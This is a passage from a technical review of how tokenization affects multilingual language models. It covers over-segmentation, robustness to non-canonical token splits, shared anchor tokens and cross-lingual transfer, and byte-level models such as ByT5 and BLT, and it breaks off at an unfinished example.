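*The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) tests mBERT and XLM-R on sentences in two orthographies, which it doesn't name. One orthography needed 2.10 to 2.35 tokens per word and the other 6.73 to 6.85. The paper reports a ratio of about 3.4, but these figures give at most 3.3.

Both models predict hidden tokens from the text around them. Since loss per token isn't comparable between the two spellings, Dixit and Dixit converted it to bits per character:

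bits per character = average loss per hidden token in bits × hidden tokens ÷ characters

On this measure, the more heavily split spelling was harder to predict. The value rose 20 percent in mBERT, from 8.06 to 9.65, and 47 percent in XLM-R, from 12.19 to 17.94. The models also processed only 0.23 sentences per second instead of 3.8.

There are two reasons to give these results little weight. First, the comparison requires both versions of the text to have the same content, and they may not. When the researchers converted text to the other spelling and back, they got an error rate of 0.31, or about 31 corrections per 100 characters. Second, the slowdown is too large for their explanation. If computing time grew with the square of the number of tokens, 3.3 times as many tokens would take about 11 times as long, but the reported slowdown was 16.5 times.

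The losses are implausibly high. At 12.19 bits per character, the loss on a five-letter word is 61 bits, or at least 26 bits per token in the spelling that is split less. Guessing at random among XLM-R's roughly 250,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 18 bits per token. Either the calculation contains an error or the model could not process even the easier spelling.

Even if the figures are correct, the cause would still be unknown, because the models may have been trained on much less text in the heavily split spelling. Dixit and Dixit also measured only the models' predictions and speed. To find out whether heavy splitting weakens concept features, they would have to compare the two spellings layer by layer, for example by measuring how closely the model's representation of each spelling aligns with that of an English translation.

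### Cutting the same text more finely

Researchers can also change the tokens without changing the spelling. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical tokenization, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, "cat" could be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters. Non-canonical splits present familiar text to the model as an unusual sequence of tokens.

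Instruction-tuned models handle unusual splits of English text surprisingly well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 20 benchmarks, with the text split either randomly or into single characters. The table shows the share of its normal performance that each model kept.

| | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
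| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Unfamiliar splits can even improve accuracy. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 36.5 percent of questions about adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers with its normal tokens, and 70.2 percent when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas. In this case, the new tokens have a more consistent meaning than the old ones.

Models without instruction tuning did much worse, but they may still have understood the input. When a recipe request was split into single letters, one of these models began its answer with "I aam glade". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat split words as misspelled, and that a base model continues in the same style. After instruction tuning, a model no longer has to imitate the style of the request. A model can therefore represent a strangely split input fairly well and still produce poor output.

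Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the test in 27 languages on six benchmarks. Random splits lowered scores by an average of 24 percent across languages in Llama 3.1 8B, 11 percent in Qwen3 8B and 10 percent in Gemma 3 12B. Splitting text into single characters lowered them by 41, 16 and 21 percent, respectively. In Qwen3, English accuracy stayed close to normal even with the finest splits, while accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell further.

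More pieces also make the text longer, which could lower scores by itself, so Ghosh and Jyothi reran a science test using only splits of nearly the same length as the normal one. The table gives some of their results for splits with up to 5 percent more tokens. The scores appear to come from Qwen3 8B, since their average matches the one reported for that model.

| Accuracy | Normal split | Different split | Relative change |
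|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 | −0.1% |
| French | 80.9 | 81.3 | +0.5% |
| Chinese | 86.9 | 86.7 | −0.2% |
| German | 83.0 | 81.5 | −1.8% |
| Hindi | 66.9 | 62.5 | −6.6% |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 | −6.8% |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 | −9.9% |
| Basque | 45.6 | 41.1 | −9.9% |
| Nepali | 57.6 | 50.8 | −11.8% |

The differences between languages therefore don't depend on longer sequences. When length was controlled, the average loss across all 24 languages in the comparison was 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 points for random splits of any length, so Ghosh and Jyothi's claim that the loss "largely persists" is too strong. Length doesn't necessarily cause the other 3.7 points, because a split with only a few more tokens probably also leaves more words unchanged.

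The study includes one test of internal representations, in which the researchers used the last token's vector after the final layer to find each sentence's translation. Unfamiliar splits reduced retrieval accuracy in all three models, and high-resource European languages, which had the best scores, lost the most. This is nearly the opposite of the benchmark results, possibly because languages with low retrieval scores had little accuracy to lose. The final layer is also too close to the model's language-specific output to reveal much about shared concepts.

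### Does familiarity help a model repair splits?

A model trained on a lot of text in a language should be better at recovering from a strange split, because it has learned the language's spelling and can often predict a word from the context. The small losses in English, French and Chinese fit this explanation, as do the larger ones in Basque and Nepali.

However, the splits may also be less harmful in some languages. English takes up a large share of most vocabularies, so a piece of an English word is often a common token with a well-trained embedding. A two-character Chinese token splits into characters that usually have their own meanings. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of training data, vocabulary allocation and other differences between languages.

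Researchers tested whether a question's usual number of tokens per word predicts whether a model gets it wrong after the text is split differently. In English and Chinese, models were more likely to get questions with more tokens per word wrong, with regression coefficients of −1.11 and −0.97. The coefficients for Basque and Italian were only −0.14 and −0.15. The link between heavy splitting and fragile performance within a language therefore varies considerably from one language to another.

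A model's familiarity with how text is split may matter as much as its familiarity with the language. Ghosh and Jyothi left some languages out of their main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters. A Gujarati sentence can typically be split in only about 13 ways with Qwen3's tokenizer, but in around 10⁶⁰ ways with Gemma 3's. The researchers tested seven of these languages separately, and the table shows four.

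| Accuracy | Qwen3 8B, normal | Qwen3 8B, characters | Gemma 3 12B, normal | Gemma 3 12B, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7 | 53.0 | 65.6 | 47.0 |
| Gujarati | 54.3 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 50.3 |
| Kannada | 47.4 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 39.6 |
| Telugu | 42.7 | 42.0 | 44.8 | 36.0 |

Gemma 3 scored higher than Qwen3 in all seven languages with its normal tokens, but lower in six of them with single characters. The most likely reason is that Qwen3 processed these languages in very small pieces throughout its training and learned to combine them, while Gemma 3 had little such training. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

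If this explanation is right, tests with unfamiliar splits make ordinary over-segmentation look more harmful than it is, because a model that always receives Gujarati in small pieces has had the chance to learn how they fit together. But learning to combine the pieces may have used training examples or layers that the model could have used for something else, and these tests would not detect that.

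A small amount of fine-tuning in English doesn't remove the accuracy loss from splitting text into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 on up to 30 copies of each of 1,116 English science questions. When the copies were split in different ways, average accuracy across languages on single-character text rose to 69.2 percent, compared with 67.9 percent when all copies were split normally and 66.0 percent without fine-tuning. Accuracy on normally split text also rose, so the relative loss from single characters hardly changed, from 16.0 to 15.5 percent.

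Researchers could test familiarity more directly by training several models with the same tokenizer on different amounts of text in one language, then giving them all the same unfamiliar splits. If the models trained on more text lost less accuracy, the difference couldn't come from the script, the vocabulary or the structure of the language.

### Merging split characters

Churchill and Skiena made the opposite change by giving Llama 3.2 1B a new token for each character its tokenizer had split. They averaged the model's final vectors over each sentence, with and without the new tokens, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages.

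The simplest method, which gave each new token the mean of the old pieces' embeddings, was also the best on average. The similarity differed widely between languages.

| | New tokens as share of text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese (traditional) | 93% | 0.98 |
| Hebrew | 79% | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 78% | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 87% | 0.73 |
| Bengali | 84% | 0.72 |
| Amharic | 79% | 0.62 |

A high similarity suggests that the split did little lasting damage, but a low one is harder to interpret. The split may have affected how the model represented the text, or the new embedding may have been a poor substitute for the character, since averaging loses the order of the pieces.

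The model may start to combine pieces of Amharic characters in its first layer. When Churchill and Skiena used linear regression to calculate the new embeddings from the pieces' vectors after that layer, the similarity rose from 0.62 to 0.77. The first layer may therefore add information about the character that the separate embeddings don't contain. However, the similarity fell in the other 11 languages with the same method.

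The similarity scores also have no baseline. The researchers point out that a model would score a perfect 1 if it gave every sentence the same vector. They suggest a retrieval test instead, which would match each sentence's new vector to its old one. Without such a test or a measure of accuracy, the experiment can't show whether merging characters helps or harms the model's understanding.

### What each experiment changes

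None of these experiments trains two models on the same text split differently, so they can't show what a model would have learned from larger tokens. They also differ in how much they change at once.

| Study | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Karne | Script and tokens | Language, meaning, model and, almost exactly, the number of tokens |
| Saji and colleagues, patching test | Script and tokens | Language, concept and model |
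| Dixit and Dixit | Spelling, tokens and number of tokens | Model and, only roughly, the content |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, random splits | Tokens and number of tokens | Text, script and model |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, equal lengths | Tokens | Text, script, model and, within 5 percent, the number of tokens |
| Churchill and Skiena | Tokens for split characters and number of tokens | Text, script and the model's layers |

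## Do languages share concepts because they share subwords?

The evidence is mixed on whether two languages share concepts simply because they share tokens. Models can arrange meanings in similar ways in two languages that have no tokens in common, but shared tokens help connect the two arrangements. They help most when they are frequent and mean the same thing in both languages.

### The anchor hypothesis

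Researchers call a token that occurs in two languages an anchor. It has one row in the embedding table, so training on either language changes the same vector. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) gives "DNA" and "Paris" as examples of words that appear in many languages with the same meaning. If "Paris" often occurs near "city" in English and near "ville" in French, the model has to use the same vector for "Paris" in both contexts. This could push "city" and "ville" closer together, although neither is an anchor. The hypothesis is that enough anchors pull whole languages into the same space.

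If this is right, over-segmentation could weaken feature sharing without using up any layers. A name or loanword that the tokenizer keeps whole can be an anchor with a clear meaning. If the tokenizer splits it, the fragments may still occur in both languages, but they carry little information about the word.

### Measuring overlap

Type overlap compares the sets of tokens that two languages use. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, define it as:

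type overlap = tokens that occur in both languages ÷ tokens that occur in at least one

Suppose an invented tokenizer uses five tokens for English ("actor", "Batman", "pie", "ta" and "ble") and five for Spanish ("actor", "Batman", "pie", "ta" and "rde"). Four tokens occur in both languages and six in at least one, so the overlap is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. But only two of the four shared tokens, "actor" and "Batman", have the same meaning in both languages.

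| Anchor | In English | In Spanish | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| actor | performer | performer | Cognate |
| Batman | the character | the character | Name |
| pie | baked dish | foot | False friend |
| ta | start of "table" | start of "tarde" (afternoon) | Fragment |

Type overlap gives a rare token the same weight as a common one. A second measure corrects this by counting running text:

frequency-weighted overlap = occurrences of shared tokens in one language's text ÷ all tokens in that text

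The share of text made up of shared tokens has a separate value for each language. With XLM-R's tokenizer, English and Arabic have a type overlap of 70 percent in Kallini and colleagues' web text, and shared tokens make up 96 percent of the English text and 61 percent of the Arabic. These figures are high for languages with different scripts, probably because web pages in each language contain some text in the other, and a token counts as shared even if it occurs only once in one of the languages.

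### Early experiments on mBERT

The dispute began with mBERT, which transfers skills between languages even though it was not trained on translations. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained models to recognise names in one language and tested them in another, using 16 languages. With a BERT model trained only on English, scores fell as subword overlap between the two languages fell, and were near zero when the languages used different scripts. mBERT's scores hardly depended on overlap over a wide range, and were still between 40 and 70 percent for pairs with almost no overlap. The mBERT results are evidence against the idea that shared subwords act as anchors between languages, although later papers cite the study in support of it.

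*Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) found that languages with more shared tokens transferred better to each other, according to *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021). This correlation can't isolate the effect of shared tokens, because closely related languages also have similar grammar.

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) invented a language called Fake-English to separate the two. They replaced every character of English text with a different Unicode character, which preserved the grammar, word order and word frequencies but removed all subword overlap with the other language. They then trained bilingual models on English or Fake-English together with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. The main test was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither,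 so guessing scores about 33 percent.

Without subword overlap, XNLI accuracy fell by 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.5 in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian. Name recognition scores rose slightly in Spanish and Hindi and fell significantly only in Russian. Scrambling the word order did much more harm. In Hindi, it reduced XNLI accuracy from 59.6 to 43.1 percent and the name recognition score from 62.9 to 2.9. K and colleagues concluded that similar structure between languages matters far more than shared tokens.

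Wu and colleagues varied the number of anchors in models trained on English with French, Russian or Chinese. To remove all anchors, they added a language label to every vocabulary entry, so that "Paris" in English and "Paris" in French became separate tokens. To add anchors, they used a dictionary to replace some words in the training text with translations. The table shows averages over the three language pairs, after the models were trained on each task in English only.

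| | No anchors | Natural anchors | Extra anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 69.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Name recognition | 65.6 | 64.8 | 67.5 |
| Sentence structure | 52.0 | 52.8 | 53.1 |

Removing the anchors lowered scores on XNLI and sentence parsing by only about one point, and name recognition improved slightly. Adding extra anchors helped most in Chinese, raising XNLI accuracy from 68.9 percent with natural anchors to 72.1 percent.

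Sharing layers mattered much more than sharing tokens. In an eight-layer model, XNLI accuracy fell by 3.4 points when each language had its own first three layers, and by 22.6 points when six layers were separate. The early layers, where models rebuild words from tokens, therefore don't need to be the same for both languages. This fits the three-phase picture, in which languages share the most in the middle layers.

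### Other links between languages

Even a model with no shared words may have other connections between its languages. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, looked for them in very small BERT models, which they trained on the New Testament in English and Fake-English. Their Fake-English used the same splits as English but a separate set of token numbers. They combined the accuracy of word translation and sentence retrieval in two layers:

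score = (translation, Layer 0 + translation, Layer 8 + retrieval, Layer 0 + retrieval, Layer 8) ÷ 4

The original model scored 0.88, 0.79, 0.16 and 0.97 on the four parts, or 0.70 overall, although the two languages had no words in common. The researchers then removed the three remaining links between the languages: the vectors for a token's position in the text and the segment it belongs to, the special tokens, such as the symbol that marks a hidden word, and the random words that BERT's training substitutes for some hidden words, which can come from the other language.

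| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Separate position and segment vectors | 0.30 |
| Separate special tokens | 0.66 |
| No random words | 0.68 |
| All three changes | 0.12 |
| All three changes in a much larger model | 0.00 |
| Reversed word order in Fake-English | 0.01 |

The model predicted hidden words about equally well with and without the three links, so its lower score doesn't mean it learned the languages badly. Dufter and Schütze suggest that a small model has to use its parameters efficiently, so it represents both languages together, while a larger one has room to represent them separately.

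The setting favoured alignment, because both languages had the same sentences. When each language had a different half of the text, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25 even with all the links in place. The models are also tiny, with vectors of 64 numbers. But the experiment shows that the languages in the earlier studies still shared some input despite having no shared vocabulary, since the position vectors alone made a large difference.

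### False friends and real friends

Kallini and colleagues studied the same question with models that predict the next token, as most current language models do. They also separated anchors by meaning. They trained 24 models with 12 layers each, one for each combination of six language pairs and four kinds of overlap. They trained each model on English and one other language.

All four settings used the same text, split in the same way, and differed only in how the tokens were numbered. The researchers first ran the XLM-R tokenizer, which has *N* entries, and chose which tokens the two languages would share. In one of the languages, they then added *N* to the number of every token that wasn't shared. For example, if token 500 was shared, both languages used the same embedding for it; otherwise, that language used token 500 + *N*, with its own embedding. This kept fertility and token frequency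 fixed, which was not possible in earlier comparisons of natural languages.

To judge whether a token means the same thing in both languages, they took 100 occurrences in each, ran the sentences through XLM-R and averaged the token's vectors from Layer 5. The cosine similarity of the two averages gave a score for each token. They then created four settings:

- *Full overlap* keeps all the tokens that the languages naturally share.
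- *High-similarity overlap* keeps only the half of the scored tokens with the most similar meanings.
- *Low-similarity overlap* keeps only the other half.
- *No overlap* gives the languages entirely separate tokens.

The scored tokens are only part of the natural overlap. English and Spanish, for example, share 73,455 tokens, but the two halves contain 44,204 of them, probably because the others were too rare to score.

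The first test compared the models' vectors at Layer 6. If a model has aligned the two languages by meaning, tokens with similar meanings should have more similar vectors than false friends do. The difference was 1.3 to 5.1 standard deviations with full or high-similarity overlap, but only 0.5 to 1.0 with no overlap. The models therefore aligned the languages to some extent without shared subwords, but much less than with them.

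In the more distant languages (Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili), low-similarity overlap led the models to give tokens with different meanings more similar vectors than tokens with the same meaning, by 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations. There was no difference in Spanish and German. Kallini and colleagues think the context in these closer languages partly corrects for the misleading overlap.

For the second test, they trained the models on XNLI in English and tested them in the other language.

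| XNLI accuracy | Full | High-similarity | Low-similarity | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without anchors, the models scored near chance in most languages, although they scored 76 to 78 percent in English. Question answering showed the same pattern: the Spanish score was 52.8 with full overlap and 7.5 with none.

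In Arabic, sharing high-similarity tokens gave almost the same accuracy as full overlap, although these tokens made up only 10 percent of the Arabic text. Low-similarity tokens made up 8 percent, and sharing them gave accuracy 12 points lower. Similarity in meaning therefore seems to matter more than the amount of overlap. Each setting has only one model per language pair, so differences of a few points could come from the random starting weights, but the drop with no overlap is too large and consistent to be explained that way.

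### Why the results differ

Removing all anchors lowered scores by about 1 point in 2019 and by an average of 25 points in 2025. Kallini and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements to different setups and to factors such as token frequency, but they don't test what caused this gap.

The type of model is the most plausible explanation. BERT-style models have the extra links that Dufter and Schütze found, and Wu and colleagues note that the random words inserted during their own training could come from the other language. The 2025 models predict the next token, so their training uses no symbol for hidden words and no random words. They also use rotary encoding instead of position vectors. Removing the shared tokens may therefore have removed the last direct link at the input. The near-chance results are similar to the score of 0.12 that Dufter and Schütze got when they cut all three links.

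Model size is a less likely explanation, because Wu and colleagues' models have vectors of the same length and only four fewer layers. A direct test would be to train both types of model on the same text, with the same tokens either shared between languages or kept separate.

Most pairs of natural languages share at least some digits, punctuation marks or foreign names. The drop without anchors shows what anchors contribute, but ordinary languages with few anchors may not face the same loss.

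### Learning a fact in one language and using it in another

A skill such as judging inferences could carry over more easily than a fact. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested facts by adding 2,048 invented ones to the training text, such as one about a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. The model saw each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. The researchers fitted its accuracy in one language to both counts:

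accuracy = *a* + *b*(own) × times seen in the same language + *b*(other) × times seen in the other language

sharing score = 100 × *b*(other) ÷ *b*(own)

A score of 100 means that seeing a fact in the other language helps the model as much as seeing it in the test language, and a score of 0 means it doesn't help at all. Small negative scores come from noise.

The cleanest experiment used two copies of English that were split identically but shared no tokens, much like Fake-English. The 360-million-parameter model had a sharing score of −2.6, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored −1.5. In the earlier BERT-style experiment of K and colleagues, a model trained on XNLI in Fake-English scored 78.0 percent in Fake-English and 77.5 percent in English, so the skill transferred almost perfectly. The results may differ because facts are harder to share than skills, or because the models are of different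 types.

The researchers then let the two copies share some tokens completely.

| Shared part of the vocabulary | Share of running text | Sharing score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | −1.3 |
| 0.5% | 29% | 43.1 |
| 2% | 50% | 59.9 |
| 8% | 69% | 66.9 |
| 8%, less frequent tokens | 47% | 51.7 |
| 64% | 96% | 89.0 |

A few hundred very common tokens were enough for substantial sharing. The two sets with 8 percent of the vocabulary differ by 15 points, so how often the anchors occur matters as well as how many there are.

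Sharing every token had no effect when the tokens' meanings didn't match. When the researchers scrambled the token numbers in one copy, so that each token stood for a different piece of a word in each copy, the score was −2.6 again. This result may still be compatible with the finding that even low-similarity overlap helps. The low-similarity setting contains the lower half of a ranking, so many of its tokens may still have related uses, while scrambling removes any relation.

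Natural languages shared much less. Gaber and colleagues trained the smaller model on English and Arabic, then tried several ways of representing Arabic with English tokens. The most successful method replaced each Arabic word with an English translation from a dictionary but kept the Arabic word order and grammar.

| Form of the other language | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 0.9 | 1.9 |
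| Each word translated | 12.6 | 23.3 |
| Each word replaced by an unrelated English word | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Latin letters only | −0.3 | not reported |

The translation had to be reversible, so the researchers added a number when two Arabic words had the same English translation. Partly for this reason, the new Arabic text needed 30 percent more tokens than the original, but facts still carried over better. This kind of sharing seems to depend more on whether a token has a counterpart with the same meaning than on how many tokens the text takes.

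When the researchers replaced Arabic tokens with their direct English equivalents, where these existed, the sharing score was only 1.6, even though these anchors covered 47 percent of the English text and 35 percent of the Arabic. Between the two copies of English, anchors that also covered 47 percent gave a score of 51.7. Frequent anchors with the right meaning were therefore not enough for Arabic, possibly because its grammar differs from English grammar and many of its words have no exact English equivalent.

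The size of the improvement for Arabic is uncertain. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, but the sharing score assumes a straight line. A formula that accounts for the levelling-off fits the data better and gives Arabic a score of 0.49 with translated words and 0.15 without. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the better-fitting formula doesn't isolate the effect of the other language as clearly. Arabic scores higher with translated words under both formulas, but whether the remaining barrier looks large or almost complete depends on the formula. Each configuration was also trained only once.

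### How splitting inflates overlap

A high token overlap between languages can be a sign of poor tokenization. English "ear" and Spanish "era" (was) have no overlap as whole tokens. If a tokenizer splits them into letters, both become "e", "a" and "r", so their overlap is 1, even though their meanings are still unrelated. Kallini and colleagues note that over-segmentation artificially raises overlap in this way for low-resource languages.

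Byte tokens can increase overlap even between languages written in different scripts. In UTF-8, every Hindi and Bengali letter begins with the same byte, so a tokenizer that falls back on single bytes gives the two languages a shared token in every letter. That byte identifies only the group of scripts the text belongs to.

Weighting by frequency doesn't solve the problem, because short pieces are common. For English and Spanish, the low-similarity tokens make up 77 percent of the English text and the high-similarity tokens only 21 percent, although both groups contain the same number of distinct tokens. A raw overlap figure therefore mostly reflects tokens whose meanings match less well.

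This could hide a real effect of anchors in comparisons between languages. Suppose a tokenizer keeps names and loanwords whole in one language and cuts them into letters in another. The second language may overlap more with English but have fewer useful anchors. If it also transfers less well, overlap would appear harmful. To avoid this, researchers have to hold the splits fixed, as Kallini and colleagues did, or measure correspondence in another way.

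### Token alignability

Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, propose a measure that doesn't require the two languages to share any strings. They run a statistical word aligner on tokenized translations to estimate which tokens correspond, based on how regularly they appear in matching sentences. For example, English "dog" tends to appear in a sentence when Spanish "perro" appears in its translation, even though the strings differ. They use the alignments to calculate a token alignability score for each language pair, either in one direction or for both directions together.

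Token alignability predicted transfer between languages better than token overlap, which compares how often the languages use the same tokens. Alignability also correlated with representation alignment inside the model. Over-segmentation should increase overlap but lower alignability, because a letter or byte that occurs in half of all words adds to the overlap but has no regular counterpart in the translation.

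The results are correlations, and languages whose tokens align well with English may also resemble it in grammar. Still, the results suggest that a model can use regular correspondences between tokens as well as identical strings. If so, a tokenizer that produces meaningful pieces could help the model share features between languages, even those written in different scripts.

### Models trained on one language each

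Separately trained models provide a stricter test of whether anchors are necessary, because they share neither tokens nor layers. Wu and colleagues had already aligned BERT models for different languages after training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) extended this to models that predict the next token. It compared nine small models, each with its own vocabulary and trained on about a gigabyte of text in a different language.

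The first test measured how similarly two models arrange the same sentences, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78 for translations and 0.17 for the same sentences paired at random. Scores were higher for languages with more similar sentence structure and for models trained on more text. The English and Amharic models also scored well above their random baseline, although the two languages have different scripts and very different histories. Each model had a tokenizer for its own language, so the test doesn't show what happens when a shared tokenizer splits Amharic heavily.

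Two similar patterns can still point in different directions, like two copies of a map of which one is upside down. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a rotation *W* that turns one model's sentence vectors, *X*, into the other's, *Y*:

choose *W* to minimise ‖*XW* − *Y*‖², with *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*

The condition on *W* lets it rotate or reflect the vectors but not stretch them. The researchers calculated *W* from about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on others. They found the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time with *W*, compared with 0.2 percent without it.

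They also used the rotation in activation patching. For example, they took the vector at "France" from an English model reading "The capital of France is", rotated it, and used it to replace the vector for another country in a German model. The German model then usually gave more probability to the French capital. Across five languages, this worked in 66 to 85 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for random vectors and 76 to 98 percent for vectors from the same model. Any rise in probability counted as a success, so these figures don't measure how often the answer changed. The researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language.

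These models developed similar representations without anchors, but they didn't share concept features because nothing made them represent the same meaning in the same direction. The translated sentences later supplied the information needed to match those directions. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, the same problem occurred within a single model trained on two copies of English. The model arranged the embeddings of the two copies similarly but didn't align them. Matching tokens had an average embedding similarity of 0.01, which a single linear map raised to 0.56.

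### Are anchors necessary?

Two languages can have similarly arranged representations without anchors, as they do in separately trained models. BERT-style models can also transfer between languages without anchors. Anchors may be close to necessary for transfer in small models that predict the next token, because these models nearly failed without any, but this may not be true of large models. Karne found that Gemma 3 uses many of the same features for Serbian in its two alphabets, although the words have no tokens in common. However, Gemma 3 was trained on many other languages, and text that mixes the alphabets could provide indirect links.

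Anchors are clearly not enough to make languages share concepts. Scrambled tokens transferred no facts between two copies of English, and even correct translations of common words hardly helped in Arabic. In Hua and colleagues' Othello experiments, four shared tokens produced almost perfect alignment, but training on one artificial language still didn't improve performance in the other.

The best-supported view is that similar structure gives two languages similar representations, and anchors help the model align them. Over-segmentation could weaken this alignment by replacing meaningful anchors with fragments, even in a model with plenty of layers. Researchers could measure this effect by splitting names and loanwords in one model, keeping the same words whole in another, and leaving all other tokens unchanged. If the language's other words were less aligned with English in the first model,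 the loss of anchors would be the cause, because those words would need no extra processing.

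## What do byte-level models show?

A byte-level model uses the 256 possible bytes as its tokens, instead of a learned vocabulary divided among languages. It has to build every word of every language from small pieces, including the English words that a subword tokenizer keeps whole. Byte-level models can therefore help test whether English concepts form early because English words are often single tokens. If so, English should lose that advantage in a byte-level model.

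Languages are still unequal in byte-level models, because UTF-8 uses more bytes for some scripts than for others. Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026), in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, counted the bytes in 1,004 sentences and their translations. The Hindi sentences took 2.59 times as many bytes as the English ones, while the Chinese sentences took 0.94 times as many. A model trained on equal numbers of bytes in Hindi and English would therefore be trained on much less content in Hindi.

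Extra bytes may also help. *ByT5* compared a byte-level model with an equally large one with a vocabulary of 47,198 characters, and the byte-level model scored higher on all three tests, by less than one point each. The researchers suspect that longer sequences give non-Latin scripts more computation, but they also note that the character model set aside parameters for rare characters.

### A deeper encoder

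ByT5, Google's byte-level model, uses extra early layers to assemble words. It has two stacks of layers, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The two stacks are equally deep in mT5, the subword model Google adapted to make ByT5, but ByT5's encoder is three times as deep as its decoder. In the Base size, mT5 has 12 layers in each stack, while ByT5 has 18 in the encoder and 6 in the decoder.

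To test this choice, the researchers trained several models with 48 layers of the same width and varied how many were in the encoder. The table shows XNLI accuracy after training only on English examples, a question-answering score, and a summarization score.

| Encoder / decoder layers | XNLI | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5, 36 / 12 | 78.3 | 87.8 | 12.3 |
| ByT5, 24 / 24 | 75.4 | 83.0 | 7.1 |
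| ByT5, 12 / 36 | 73.5 | 83.1 | 8.3 |
| mT5, 36 / 12 | 81.5 | 87.1 | 10.8 |
| mT5, 24 / 24 | 81.1 | 85.3 | 10.1 |

Moving 12 layers from the decoder to the encoder raised ByT5's scores by 2.9, 4.8 and 5.2 points, but mT5's by only 0.4, 1.8 and 0.7. This is good evidence that a model needs more encoder layers when words are split into very small pieces. But the benefit doesn't grow steadily with each encoder layer, since the model with only 12 did as well on question answering as the one with equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers, and better on summarization.

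The researchers think the encoder has to learn a "soft lexicon" that connects spellings with meanings, in place of mT5's large embedding table. If so, the model lacks capacity rather than depth. But another of their comparisons suggests that depth matters more. The released ByT5-Large also has 36 encoder and 12 decoder layers, but its layers are wider and it has almost twice as many parameters as the narrower version in the table. It scored only 1.4 points higher on XNLI, about the same on question answering and 0.8 points lower on summarization. If the model mainly lacked capacity, the wider layers should have helped more.

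Results for individual languages are also weak evidence that models do worse when they have to build words from more pieces. mT5's tokens average 2.5 bytes in Maltese and 9.0 in Khmer, so switching to bytes lengthens Khmer text much more. mT5 tended to do better in languages with long tokens, such as Thai and Telugu, and ByT5 in those with shorter tokens, such as Indonesian and Vietnamese. But the gap between the two models was fairly stable across languages, and the researchers saw no clear trend by script or morphology.

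A model can also do some of the assembly before its first layer. Wang and colleagues' byte-level models add embeddings for short byte sequences to the embeddings of single bytes, so the vector at each byte already contains information about its neighbours. This could bring back part of the vocabulary problem, because the model would learn the best embeddings for byte sequences that are common in its training text.

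Some models may need more training examples, as well as more layers, to learn to assemble words from small pieces. Sun, Fernandes and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Tokenizer-free Multilingual Pretrained Models*, fine-tuned mBERT and a character-level model called CANINE on varying numbers of examples. CANINE lost more accuracy than mBERT when examples were few, and the researchers suggest this was because it also had to learn to combine characters into meaningful units. But ByT5 did about as well as mT5 with few examples and better with many, perhaps because of its deeper encoder.

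### Grouping bytes into patches

Many newer byte-level models use a small network to combine neighbouring bytes into patches. A much larger network then processes one vector per patch, so its first layer can start with something closer to a word. The best-known example is the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which places its boundaries where the text is hard to predict. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) describes the method:

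1. A small language model reads the bytes and gives a probability *p* for each possible next byte.
2. From these probabilities, the method calculates the entropy, which measures how uncertain the small model is:

   entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *p*₂₅₆ log₂ *p*₂₅₆)

3. If the entropy is above a fixed threshold, the next byte starts a new patch. Otherwise, it joins the current one.
4. The large transformer runs once for each patch.

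If the small model assigns almost all the probability to one next byte, the entropy is close to 0 bits. If it splits all the probability equally among the ten digits, the entropy is 3.32 bits.

The invented entropies below show how a threshold of 2 bits could split "heart" and its Hindi translation दिल into patches. Bold numbers mark the start of a new patch.

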